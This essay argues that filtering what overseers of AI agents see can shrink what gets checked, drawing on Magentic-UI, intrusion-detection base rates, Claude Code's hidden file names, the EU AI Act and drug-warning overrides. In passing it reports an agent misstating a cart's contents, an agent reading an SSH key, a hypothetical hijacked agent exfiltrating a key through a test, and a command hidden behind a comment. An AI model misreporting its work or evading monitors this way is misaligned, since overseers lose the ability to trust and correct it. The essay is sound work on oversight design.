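# Filtering what human overseers see without shrinking what gets verified

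## How a filter on the display can shrink the checks

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task as a series of actions without a person directing each one. A human overseer reviews the actions, approves some before they take effect and steps in when the work goes wrong. One task can take hundreds of actions, and hardly anyone reads them all, so the software between the agent and the overseer shows some actions, summarises others and leaves the rest in a file.

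Filters like this are older than AI agents. Hospital prescribing systems interrupt doctors with warnings about some drug combinations but not others. Breast-screening programmes and law firms use software to decide which mammograms or documents a specialist reads first, or reads at all. This filtering saves attention and may well help people find more problems, because people who have to read everything get tired and miss things. But if the person at the screen is the only one who checks anything, whatever the filter hides goes unchecked, often without anyone having decided that it should.

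### From action to check in one run

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, lets an agent operate a web browser on a user's behalf. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology firm using it. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from the restaurant TangleTown in the online cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order.

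Each click and each page the agent opened was an action. The action log is the full record of what an agent did, whether or not anyone reads it. A trace is the account of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent system shows its user. In Magentic-UI, the trace consists of a plan, a line of text for each action, screenshots at regular intervals and a final answer, and groups of actions fold up into short summaries. The display is the part of the log, or the summary of it, that an overseer sees by default. A filter is any rule, model or person that decides which actions reach the display. By that definition, Magentic-UI has several filters: the folding, the interval between screenshots, and the rule that the agent stops for approval only before an irreversible action.

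The participant read in the trace that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

The participant read the claim on the screen, so no filter had hidden it. But the run lacked a check, which is a comparison of an action or a claim with evidence, made by a person or a program. The participant could have looked at the cart, or a few lines of code could have counted its contents and reported to the participant only if the numbers didn't match.

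Interfaces often treat what a person sees and what people or software check as a single decision, but either can happen without the other. The claim about the cart was visible, but nothing checked it. A bank's software compares every card payment with the account balance, and no clerk sees any of it. Two measures help keep the decisions separate. Completeness is how much of what happened the display contains, and coverage is the share of all actions that receive some check. A display of every action is fully complete, but coverage may still be close to zero if the reader skims.

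Salience is how strongly an individual item on the display draws attention. A red box in the middle of the screen is more salient than line 140 of a list. Designers who use tiered alerting deliberately vary the salience of warnings by severity, so that one warning blocks the user, another interrupts and another only appears in a list.

What people see affects what they check. Four of the twelve Magentic-UI users looked further only when something in the output seemed unlikely or incorrect; as one put it, "I can click into it if I see signs of inaccuracy". This is a reasonable way to limit effort, but it misses plausible errors. A report of three items in the cart looks right to a user who ordered three. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual approach of describing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability", because a list detailed enough to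 expose errors is too long to read, and a summary of the process can hide errors in its execution. Their sample is small and comes from one firm, and the cart example is a single run. That run shows that the gap between seeing and checking exists in a real interface, but it is little evidence of how common the gap is.

### Why most warnings about rare events are false

One remedy for an unreadable list of actions is to display only the suspicious ones. This works less well when harmful actions are rare, and the effect of rarity is larger than most people expect.

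*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical example. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it gives the right result for 99% of people who have the disease and 99% of people who don't. In a population of a million, 100 people are ill, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1%, or 9,999, also test positive. So of the 10,098 people who test positive, just under 1% are ill. The test is accurate, but healthy people outnumber the ill so heavily that a small error rate among them produces nearly all the positives. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring that imbalance when judging what a positive result means.

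Axelsson carried the reasoning over to intrusion detection, software that searches a computer network's records for break-ins. The article assumes a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. In blocks of ten records, that makes 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

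P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

P(I) is the base rate, here 2 in 100,000. P(A | I) is the detection rate. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is 1 minus the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items that a filter or checker lets through. P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 100 harmless events a day raise an alarm. Even if the detector catches both intrusions, only 2 of its 102 alarms, or 2%, are real. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000. The detection rate has much less effect on the share of alarms that are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are still real when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

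One security officer could perhaps investigate a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson argued that the officer would soon stop wanting to. Alert fatigue is reduced attention to warnings after many that needed no action. An override is a user's decision to proceed despite a warning, whether or not that decision is right. When 98 warnings in 100 are false, most overrides are right, so the habit is hard to argue against. Doctors override most of the drug warnings they receive. Burglars seem to have known about this effect early on. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice to tackle an alarm system during a building's normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and slow to react.

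The number of false alarms people will tolerate is less certain than the arithmetic. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research on plant control in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research seemed to show that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. The threshold may be different for someone supervising an agent, but a detector only 2% of whose alarms are real is far from meeting any threshold near that one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

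In Axelsson's installation, an event that raises no alarm is almost certain to be harmless, whatever the detection rate. Even if the detector never caught an intrusion, the absence of an alarm would correctly indicate safety 99.998% of the time, because 99,998 of every 100,000 events are harmless. An overseer who judges a filter by how seldom an unflagged item turns out badly will therefore rate a worthless filter and an excellent one about the same. The miss rate does distinguish them, but measuring it requires someone to sample what the filter hides, because the missed items don't appear on the display.

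### What a filter gains and what it loses

A short formula brings these quantities together. Let s be the share of harmful actions that the filter shows. Let d be the chance of catching a harmful action that is on the display, and h the chance of catching one that is hidden. Then

share of harmful actions found = s × d + (1 − s) × h

The filter's miss rate is 1 − s. If the filter concentrates the overseer's attention, d includes that effect. When the reader of the display is the only checker, h is zero.

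In this invented example, an agent takes 200 actions, 4 of them harmful. Without a filter, the overseer sees all 200 and catches each harmful one with probability 0.15, which gives 0.6 finds on average. (In the formula, s = 1 and d = 0.15.) A filter then cuts the display to 20 actions, including 3 of the 4 harmful ones. With less to read, the overseer catches each of those three with probability 0.6 and finds 1.8 on average, three times as many as before. But nothing examines the 180 actions left off the display, so nobody finds the fourth harmful one, and coverage is at most 10%.

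This filter is a clear improvement on average, but a far worse filter could also look acceptable by that measure. With h = 0, the filter breaks even when s × 0.6 = 0.15, or s = 0.25. A filter that shows only one harmful action in four therefore does as well on average as the full list. A company that counted the problems its reviewers found before and after installing such a filter would see no change, and might reasonably conclude that the filter had done no harm.

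It would have had a drawback, because a filter that follows a fixed rule may hide the same kind of harmful action in every run, while a reader of the full list has some chance of catching each one. Suppose ten runs each contain one action of that kind. A reader with an independent 0.15 chance of catching it in each run has about an 80% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and after one catch somebody can fix the cause. If the filter hides the action every time, the reader's chance stays at zero however many runs there are.

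The filter does better on a different measure, the chance of finding at least one of the four harmful actions. If catches are independent, that chance is 48% with the full list and 94% with the filtered display. One discovery is often enough to make people stop a run and open the whole log. The filter is therefore much more useful to a team that follows every discovery with a full inspection than to a team that corrects the one item and moves on.

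If a separate program checks the hidden actions and catches each harmful one with probability 0.5, the expected number of harmful actions found becomes 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3, and the display stays the same length.

| Arrangement | s | d | h | Average finds, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions on the display | 1 | 0.15 | none hidden | 0.6 |
| Filter, nothing checks hidden actions | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
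| Much worse filter, nothing checks hidden actions | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Filter, program checks hidden actions | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Filter hides all harm, program checks hidden actions | 0 | none shown | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Besides raising the average from 1.8 to 2.3 finds, the program makes the filter's mistakes matter less. Each harmful action that the filter wrongly hides lowers the average by d − h, which is 0.6 when nothing checks the hidden actions and 0.1 when the program does. Even a filter that hid all four harmful actions would leave an average of 2.0 finds. More generally, if both d and h are at least as high as the chance of a catch in the full list, the filtered arrangement finds at least as many harmful actions on average as reading everything, whatever the value of s.

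The formula lets s and d vary freely, but in practice raising one tends to lower the other. A designer can raise s by lowering the bar for what counts as suspicious, but then more harmless actions reach the display, which creates the problem Axelsson described. If showing the fourth harmful action required a list so long that d fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the overseer would find 1.6 harmful actions on average, down from 1.8 with three shown.

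The program also has a base-rate problem, because only one of the 180 hidden actions it examines is harmful. If it catches that one half the time and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it produces about 18 false warnings for every true one, and a person has to read them or another filter has to sort them. This is a reason to prefer checks that compare a claim with a definite fact. Counting the items in a cart should almost never raise a false alarm, while a model's judgement that an action looks suspicious often may.

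The value of h can also change if the overseer is able to open the log. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because no warning pointed to it. An overseer who has come to rely on warnings may look at hidden actions less often than one who never had them, in which case h falls as the overseer's trust in the filter grows.

### Conclusions without their evidence

Large organisations had a version of this problem long before software agents existed. In *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993), March and Simon called it uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. For example, a regional office makes some hopeful telephone calls and reports expected sales of 10,000 units. Headquarters then plans production around that figure without seeing how uncertain it is, because the report leaves out the calls.

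The term has lasted. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave it a full chapter in *Organization and Decision*. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019) traced the influence of March and Simon's book on management research and found that scholars still used its concepts.

Huber and Richard Daft describe the mechanics in more detail in the opening chapter of *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986), a report for the US Army. Organisations cut the load of messages by routing, which sends each message to only a few units, and by summarising, which replaces a set of figures with its average or a long report with its recommendation. A good summary keeps the meaning, but the people who route and summarise need some discretion, which also lets them delay messages or change what they mean. Huber and Daft observe that researchers have studied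 distortion at length but have hardly studied faithful summarising, so the literature may make summaries look worse than they are.

In a chain of radio orders in Vietnam in 1967, division headquarters ordered, "On no occasion must hamlets be burned down." The brigade added an exception for hamlets that certainly held Viet Cong fighters. The battalion turned the exception into an instruction to burn any hamlet that might hold them. The company commander told the troops, "Burn down that hamlet," and they had no way to compare his order with the one from division. This anecdote illustrates the risk in a handoff, which is a summary or note passed from one component or reviewer to the next in place of the original evidence.

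Huber and Daft also mention management by exception, under which staff report only departures from the plan. When no out-of-stock report arrives, its absence is "a message in itself", which the manager takes to mean that the shelves are full. But no report would arrive either if the clerk who writes them were off sick. An overseer using a filtered display is in the same position as that manager for every action the display leaves out.

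Uncertainty absorption also affects the items that reach the display, so the filter's miss rate does not capture its full effect. An overseer who sees a conclusion without its evidence can judge only whether it sounds right, so d can be low even on a short, well-chosen display. Showing the false claim about the TangleTown order in a plain sentence did not help the participant catch it. A picture of the cart's contents next to the sentence would have given them something to compare it with.

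## A coding agent that stopped listing the files it read

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer types a request into a terminal, a text-only window, and the agent searches the project, reads and edits files, and runs commands. Until early 2026, the terminal listed each file the agent read. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reproduces a screen from that time, which lists package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md with the number of lines read from each. After an update, the same work appeared as "Read 3 files", and a search appeared as "Searched for 1 pattern".

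Claude Code still saved the file names to the action log, so only the display had changed. But developers had been using the names to check the agent's work, and many objected. In February, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied at length under the name bcherny on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

### What changed, and how to get the names back

A blogger called Yoshi traced the change to version 2.1.20, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026. None of the 28 entries for that version mentions the removal of the file names, so even a developer who studied the release notes would have had to discover it on screen. The only entry about how reads and searches appear describes a change of tense, to "Reading" while the agent is working and "Read" when it has finished.

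Pressing Ctrl+O opens the transcript viewer, which shows each tool call in detail. In the fullscreen version, users can also click a collapsed result to expand it. In February one user complained that Ctrl+O showed detail for only the last four messages and hid the rest behind a second shortcut. Cherny replied that slow terminals struggle to draw a lot of text at once, and promised to raise the four-message limit.

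Users could also see the file paths by turning on "verbose mode". That setting used to print far more than file names, but Cherny's team changed it to print just the paths, and users now had to press Ctrl+O to see the model's reasoning and other detail. This restored the old list for anyone who found the setting, but it annoyed people who had relied on it for the full output. Cherny conceded that the team should probably have renamed the setting.

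Anthropic kept revising the display through the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 2.1.45 | The current file or search pattern appears under the summary line while the agent is working on it |
| 20 March | 2.1.81 | Reads and searches through an outside tool server collapse into one line, "Queried" and the server's name |
| 1 April | 2.1.89 | Directory listings count as "Listed N directories" instead of "Read N files"; Claude Code stops generating summaries of the model's reasoning by default |
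| 8 April | 2.1.97 | An optional focus view shows the request, one line on tool use with the size of any edits, and the final response |
| 17 April | 2.1.113 | Multi-line commands that begin with a comment appear in full |

The February revision restored the file names, but only while a read is in progress. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a user-made patch, Claude Code has the names at that point and discards them when the line collapses. The patch keeps up to three names in brackets after the count. For longer lists, it prints the last file name and the number of others.

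The April change to reasoning summaries went further than collapsing file reads, which stay in the log, because users can't expand a summary that the software never generated. One developer had used the visible reasoning to catch the model deciding it needed to look something up and then not doing so.

In the focus view, the user depends even more on the agent's own account. On 10 April Anthropic changed this view so that Claude writes more self-contained summaries, since it "knows you only see its final message". This may well produce better summaries, but it also makes the final message a handoff to a user who has seen nothing else.

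### What developers used the names for

Most of the complaints were about catching the agent's mistakes early. A chief technology officer posting as btown explained that files with "payment" or "onboarding" in their names may belong to different parts of a large company's business. The agent can pick the wrong files and build a plan on them, which btown saw happen at least once a day. Btown wanted to know "what it's reading in the first 3 seconds" before switching to another task, and had no interest in the rest of the log.

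Another developer, steinnes, used the file names to decide when to interrupt and supply missing context, "saving thousands of tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and users pay for them or have a limited allowance. Irrelevant files also take up room in the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. A third developer complained of having to wait for the finished code changes, by which time the agent had spent $5 to $10 on the task.

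This way of working was familiar inside Anthropic. In an interview that Willison published in 2026, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled watching the first version of Claude Code closely, often refusing its requests for permission and asking, "did you check this file?" Wu was describing a weaker model and supervised later ones less closely, but several people in the February dispute said their own projects still needed close supervision.

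File names also let users spot unexpected access. A user called espeed saw Claude Code read an SSH key, a file that lets whoever holds it log in to other computers. Espeed reported this to Anthropic on 8 January, before the change, and wrote that without the name on the screen, "I wouldn't have known the extent of the issue".

In reply, dns_snek argued that anyone whose security depends on spotting one message in a stream of output was "never secure to begin with". Attention lapses, and an agent under an attacker's control could write an innocent-looking test that reads the key and sends it away, in which case the display would name only the test. Another user accepted this but still wanted the file names shown as an extra layer of security, because people can't notice a suspicious file read if it isn't displayed.

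I think dns_snek is right about deliberate theft.

 

Espeed's case was different because the agent did not try to hide what it was reading, so a file name on the screen was enough to show it.

The change was worse for ctoth, who can't see the terminal's layout and uses a screen reader. A sighted user can skip over lines that don't matter, but a screen reader reads them aloud one after another. Ctoth said the change left a choice between "no information" and "all information" and removed the usable option in between. Cherny replied that the redefined verbose mode printed only the file paths, which was what ctoth had asked for.

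Other developers didn't miss the file names. One wanted an option to hide all the code and see only plans, decisions and questions. Another, who had run experiments on product design, said users given too much to read stop paying attention and leave.

### The case for a shorter display

Cherny's main argument was that the agent's runs had become much longer. He wrote that at Claude Code's launch, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. A list of every file read during a day of work is too long to follow. He wrote that users don't want to "drown in a sea of log output" when they are looking for "specific tool calls, file edits, and so on". An edit changes the product and a command can delete data, so it makes sense to show both more prominently than a routine read.

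He called the design progressive disclosure, which means showing the most relevant information first and offering "a way to see more details when useful". He expected to hide more "as intelligence and trust increase", but he didn't think the models were ready yet.

Boris Cherny's argument about overwhelming output is a good reason to fold long lists, but a weaker reason to hide short ones, because hiding them barely shortens the output. A developer in the thread Cherny had joined pointed out that "Read 2 files" takes up almost as much space as "Read foo.cpp and bar.h", and suggested folding the list only when it grew past some limit, perhaps 5 or 15 files, which the user could set.

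As evidence, he said that Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and that the result was "an experience that most users preferred". He accepted that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users". Most users may have preferred it, but that shows little about how many of the agent's mistakes they catch, because someone who misses one has no reason to blame the display. Another commenter noted that Anthropic knows what users type, but can't tell which parts of the output they read unless it watches them work. Neither side offered a count of the mistakes users caught before and after the change.

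### The check that went with the names

When btown glanced at a file path, they were checking it against their own knowledge of where the relevant code was, although nobody had designed the display for that purpose. Each check took about a second, and a developer already watching the terminal could do dozens in a session. When the agent stopped showing file names, developers who had worked this way checked fewer reads, even though the log still held every path.

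A developer could still run the same check by expanding the line, but "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent has opened the right module, the wrong one or a private key. Cherny's phrase "when useful" assumes that the reader can tell when the details would be useful, and the count doesn't show that. A developer who wants to catch a wrong read therefore has to expand every line, which is more work than reading the old list, or expand a few and risk missing it.

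Suppose a session produces 40 collapsed lines, and one of them hides the name of a wrong file. A developer who expands two lines at random has a 5% chance of opening that one. If the names were displayed, a developer who glanced at half of the lines would have a 50% chance of seeing it, which is ten times higher. In both cases, the developer would still have to recognise that the file was wrong.

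A developer who opens the log after an hour can find out why the work went wrong, but the agent has already used the tokens. The 17 February revision helps someone watching at the start of a run, who can again see each file as the agent reads it. It helps much less if they look away and come back, because the file names have disappeared by then.

Software could take over part of this work. The sandbox in Claude Code, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach, lets users deny reads from chosen folders, and such a rule protects an SSH key better than a tired person watching a terminal. A rule for btown's problem is much harder to write, because both payment modules are legitimate parts of the project and which one is wrong depends on what btown meant by the request. btown is the best judge of that, and needs to see the file name to decide.

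Anthropic has tied the display more closely to the check in cases where a user has to approve an action. Before version 2.1.113, a command whose first line was a comment could appear without the lines below it, so a harmless comment could hide a harmful command. Anthropic described the fix as "closing a UI-spoofing vector". On 30 October, Anthropic (2026) also changed the list of recently blocked actions so that a user can approve one only if they can read it in full, even when the terminal window is just too short to show it all.

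The log also has limits. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found 379 MB of full session records on his computer and noted that Claude Code deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting. Until a fix on 14 April 2026, the program did not warn users when it failed to write part of a record, for instance because the disk was full. Full records are also a security risk. Anthropic warns that they are unencrypted, and that if the agent reads a file of passwords, the passwords end up in them.

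Still, the log was complete enough for one developer to rebuild the missing display from it. Sawers describes the resulting free program, claude-devtools, which reads the session records as Claude Code writes them and lists the file reads, searches and edits in a separate window. Its developer wanted "full observability without the noise". The program restores the missing cue for people who install it and keep the window open.

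### Cursor and the folding of edits

A related problem arose by accident in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In January 2026, users of version 2.3 complained in a forum thread, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, that the chat didn't show the names of the files the agent read. Cursor's staff treated this as a display fault and suggested that a user's additional tools might be causing it. That user had feared that the agent was failing to read files at all, and was going back to the previous version. Without the filenames, the user couldn't tell from the screen whether the files had been read.

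In July 2026 Cursor deliberately folded code changes behind a line beginning "Worked for". In one respect this goes further than Claude Code's change, because it hides edits, which Cherny wanted users to be able to find. But a hidden edit is easier to recover than a hidden read. Most programmers use version control, which can list every changed line regardless of what the agent displays, and many teams require a colleague to review those lines before accepting them. A read doesn't change the project's files, so no later review of the code will reveal that the agent consulted the wrong module or opened a key.

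However, this protection depends on how carefully the developer reviews the changes. A developer who accepts the agent's work without looking at the changed lines loses the check on edits as well.

### What the law asks of logs and overseers

The European Union's AI Act covers records and oversight in separate articles. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring as well as safety components of some regulated products. An agent that writes ordinary software usually isn't classed as high-risk, so the Act doesn't settle the argument over Claude Code.

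Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but Article 12 doesn't require anyone to read them. Other articles require the companies that supply and use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, far longer than Claude Code's default of 30 days.

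Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, detecting anomalies and stopping it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A regulator could argue that nobody can detect an anomaly in "Read 3 files". The supplier could reply that overseers can see the file names by pressing one key. The article's wording is general enough to support either argument.

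The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the log has to record who they were. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires the organisation using the system to monitor its operation and the supplier to analyse its performance after sale, but neither has to check every recorded action.

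Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society argued for combining selective, context-dependent transparency with audit rights. For a coding agent, this could mean a short display that names files when the agent starts a task or leaves the expected folders, prompting the developer to look when a glance is most useful. An auditor would have the right to open the full log and could check it for wrong reads that the display left out, provided they used that right before the log was deleted.

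## Drug warnings that doctors mostly override

The developers who objected to Claude Code's update wanted a cue put back on the screen, but hospital doctors tend to complain that they see too many warnings. When they order a risky combination of drugs, a warning blocks the screen until they respond, and in several hospitals they dismiss about nine in ten of these warnings. Doctors are often right to dismiss them, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that the warnings go unread. In some hospitals, pharmacists have reviewed dismissed warnings to measure how often the doctors were right.

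### From order to warning

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another, or when two drugs together do harm that neither would do alone. University Hospitals Leuven, a Belgian teaching hospital with 1,995 beds, has warned its doctors about interactions since 2009. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how the warnings work.

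When a doctor enters an order, the software pairs the new drug with each of the patient's other prescriptions and looks up each pair in a commercial database, which grades interactions by severity. A group of the hospital's own doctors and pharmacists has regraded the more serious ones. If a pair falls in the top class, "very severe", a pop-up interrupts the order, names the two drugs and describes what could happen to the patient. The doctor either cancels the order or overrides the warning by typing a reason and confirming it with a password. Less severe interactions produce either a pop-up that requires no reason or just an entry in an information bar.

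The software searched the seven days before and after each new prescription, so two drugs could set off a warning even if the patient never took them together. This mattered most for anticoagulants, which hinder blood clotting. A patient on two of them at once may bleed dangerously, but hospitals often switch patients from one to another, such as around an operation. A correct switch, with at least 12 hours between the two drugs, set off the same warning as a real overlap. Pairs of anticoagulants accounted for 19,143 of the 38,409 very severe warnings between January 2019 and January 2021.

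Nearly a third of the warnings were about combining two drugs that both lengthen the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram. A very long interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. The software did not check the patient's electrocardiogram, so it gave the warning even when a recent electrocardiogram was normal.

### How many warnings doctors override

Doctors in Leuven overrode 88.2% of the very severe warnings, which is a typical rate. At the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, doctors told van der Sijs, who led the hospital's prescribing project, that they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), about the problem. It reprints a review of 17 papers that she and three colleagues published in 2006, the source of the much-cited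 finding that doctors override 49% to 96% of warnings. Warnings about serious overdoses were an exception, with doctors in one hospital overriding only 27% of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies from before and after the 2006 review and found almost the same range.

Newer data show no general improvement. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted the interaction warnings that doctors received in 2020 at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode allergy warnings even more often in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, which covers 2023. The severity of the recorded allergy made almost no difference, since doctors overrode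 98.5% of the warnings about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest.

But override rates are not always high. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns a warning shown only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers, and doctors accepted it most of the time.

| Source | Data | Warnings | Share that doctors overrode |
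|---|---|---|---|
| van der Sijs | Review of papers up to 2004 | Drug warnings of several types | 49–96% |
| Poly and colleagues | Review of papers from 2000 to 2019 | Drug warnings of several types | 46–96% |
| Van De Sijpe and colleagues | Leuven, 2019–2021 | 38,409 very severe interaction warnings | 88% |
| Alanazi and colleagues | Medina, inpatients, 2020 | 7,098 interaction warnings | 92% |
| *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* | 2023 | 101,492 allergy warnings | 99% |
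| *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided alerts* | 2020–2024 | 2,361 warnings based on a patient's genes | 37% |

All of these figures count clicks, which don't always show what happened to the patient. Some doctors accept a warning and cancel the order, then enter it again, so *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* treats a warning as overridden if the patient gets the identical prescription within 48 hours. Conversely, a doctor in Leuven could override a warning, then stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram because of it, and the log would still record an override.

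When Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed the Leuven doctors, 88% of those who answered rated the warnings at least moderately useful, and almost half said a warning had led them to change a prescription in the past three months. Only about a tenth of the doctors replied, and they may like the system better than those who didn't. Still, the answers suggest that at least some doctors read the warnings.

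### When an override is the right decision

An override is an error only if the patient would have been better off without the order. Van der Sijs lists many situations in which overriding is not an error. The record may be out of date, or the patient may have taken the combination for years without trouble. There may be no good alternative, or the doctor may plan to watch for the side effect and adjust the dose. Cancelling the order can be a mistake if it deprives the patient of a drug they need.

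Checking whether overrides are right requires comparing them with the patients' records. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, did this for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had removed many false alarms from their database, and doctors there overrode a comparatively low 60% of interaction warnings. Slight and colleagues took the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and drew eight overrides at random from each. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides, or 68%, appropriate. Most of the others exposed patients to known dangers, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure from taking sildenafil (Viagra) with nitroglycerin. Because the study sampled only the heaviest overriders, it probably makes the practices look worse than they were.

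The reviewers then checked whether the doctors had done what they said they would. To override the warning, a doctor had to choose a reason from a list, most often "Will monitor as recommended". Among 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with that reason, the record showed the monitoring in only 43. Across all reasons, the record supported the doctor's choice in 214 of the 338 otherwise appropriate overrides. So only 43% of the 496 overrides both seemed appropriate and were supported by the record. In Medina, doctors gave the same monitoring reason for a third of all overrides, which Alanazi and colleagues interpret as a sign that doctors are ready to deal with the consequences. That interpretation looks generous given the results of Slight's chart review.

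Other reviewers have reached very different figures. For interaction warnings alone, Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. It was 62% in a study of a 793-bed teaching hospital and 82% in a study of six intensive care units in Boston, where staff watch patients closely. The figures vary partly because reviewers use different criteria. Slight and colleagues classed some drug pairs as inappropriate whatever the patient's condition, while a reviewer who looks at each patient's test results will excuse more overrides.

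The type of warning also matters, and a high override rate doesn't reliably mean poor decisions. The Boston doctors overrode 88.5% of the warnings they saw, and reviewers approved about four in five of the overrides they examined. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode a smaller share, 78%, of warnings about patients with weak kidneys, but reviewers approved only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides.

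Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, judged the warnings instead of the doctors. The records of 160 patients in Erlangen, Germany, carried 1,799 warnings. Two pharmacists assessed each of the 609 warnings that the software graded severe, plus 38 about duplicate prescriptions. They found 535 of these 647 factually correct, but only 105 relevant to the patient. Typically, the software warned that two drugs might raise a patient's potassium when the laboratory had just measured it as normal, or that a dose was too high for weak kidneys when the doctor had already reduced it.

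Those 105 warnings are 5.8% of the 1,799, but the true share of correct and relevant warnings could be higher because nobody assessed the 1,152 milder ones. Of the warnings that pharmacists did assess, 16% were correct and relevant. Most of Erlangen's warnings also appear only when someone presses a button, and doctors may already have dealt with some of the problems that did cause a pop-up. Even so, a doctor who acted on every severe warning in Erlangen would usually have changed a prescription for no benefit.

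### Injuries after an override

Three of the studies in van der Sijs's review looked for harm to patients after overrides and found injuries from the drug after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of them. In the study that found 6%, the reviewers thought none of the injuries had been preventable, because a drug can injure a patient even when prescribing it was the right choice.

The Boston intensive care study, which ran from July 2016 to April 2017, gives the clearest comparison. Pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides appropriate or inappropriate, and other reviewers, who did not know those judgments, looked for injuries. They found 56 possible or definite injuries after the 1,636 overrides that led to a dose. The rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 after appropriate ones, and the sixfold difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and how ill the patients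 were.

This is good evidence that pharmacists can tell a bad override from a reasonable one, but weaker evidence about how much suffering the bad ones cause. Reviewers were sure that the drug had caused the injury in only four of the 56 cases, and the most common injury was a long QT interval on an electrocardiogram, which often passes without symptoms. Judging by the rates, roughly three quarters of the injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved, because there were so many more of those, so a hospital that eliminated every inappropriate override would still have had most of the injuries.

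### Why doctors stop responding

Researchers usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but the term covers several possible causes with different remedies. Doctors might be too busy, they might have too many uninformative warnings to sort through, or they might respond to a new warning at first and gradually stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to tell these causes apart in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City.

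The clinicians received drug warnings as well as reminders about care, such as vaccinations that were due. Ancker and colleagues measured workload by each clinician's number of patients and visits, and complexity by the number of other illnesses the patients had and the number of alerts per visit. The researchers couldn't read more than a million alerts to see which were informative, so they counted repeats, alerts that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats.

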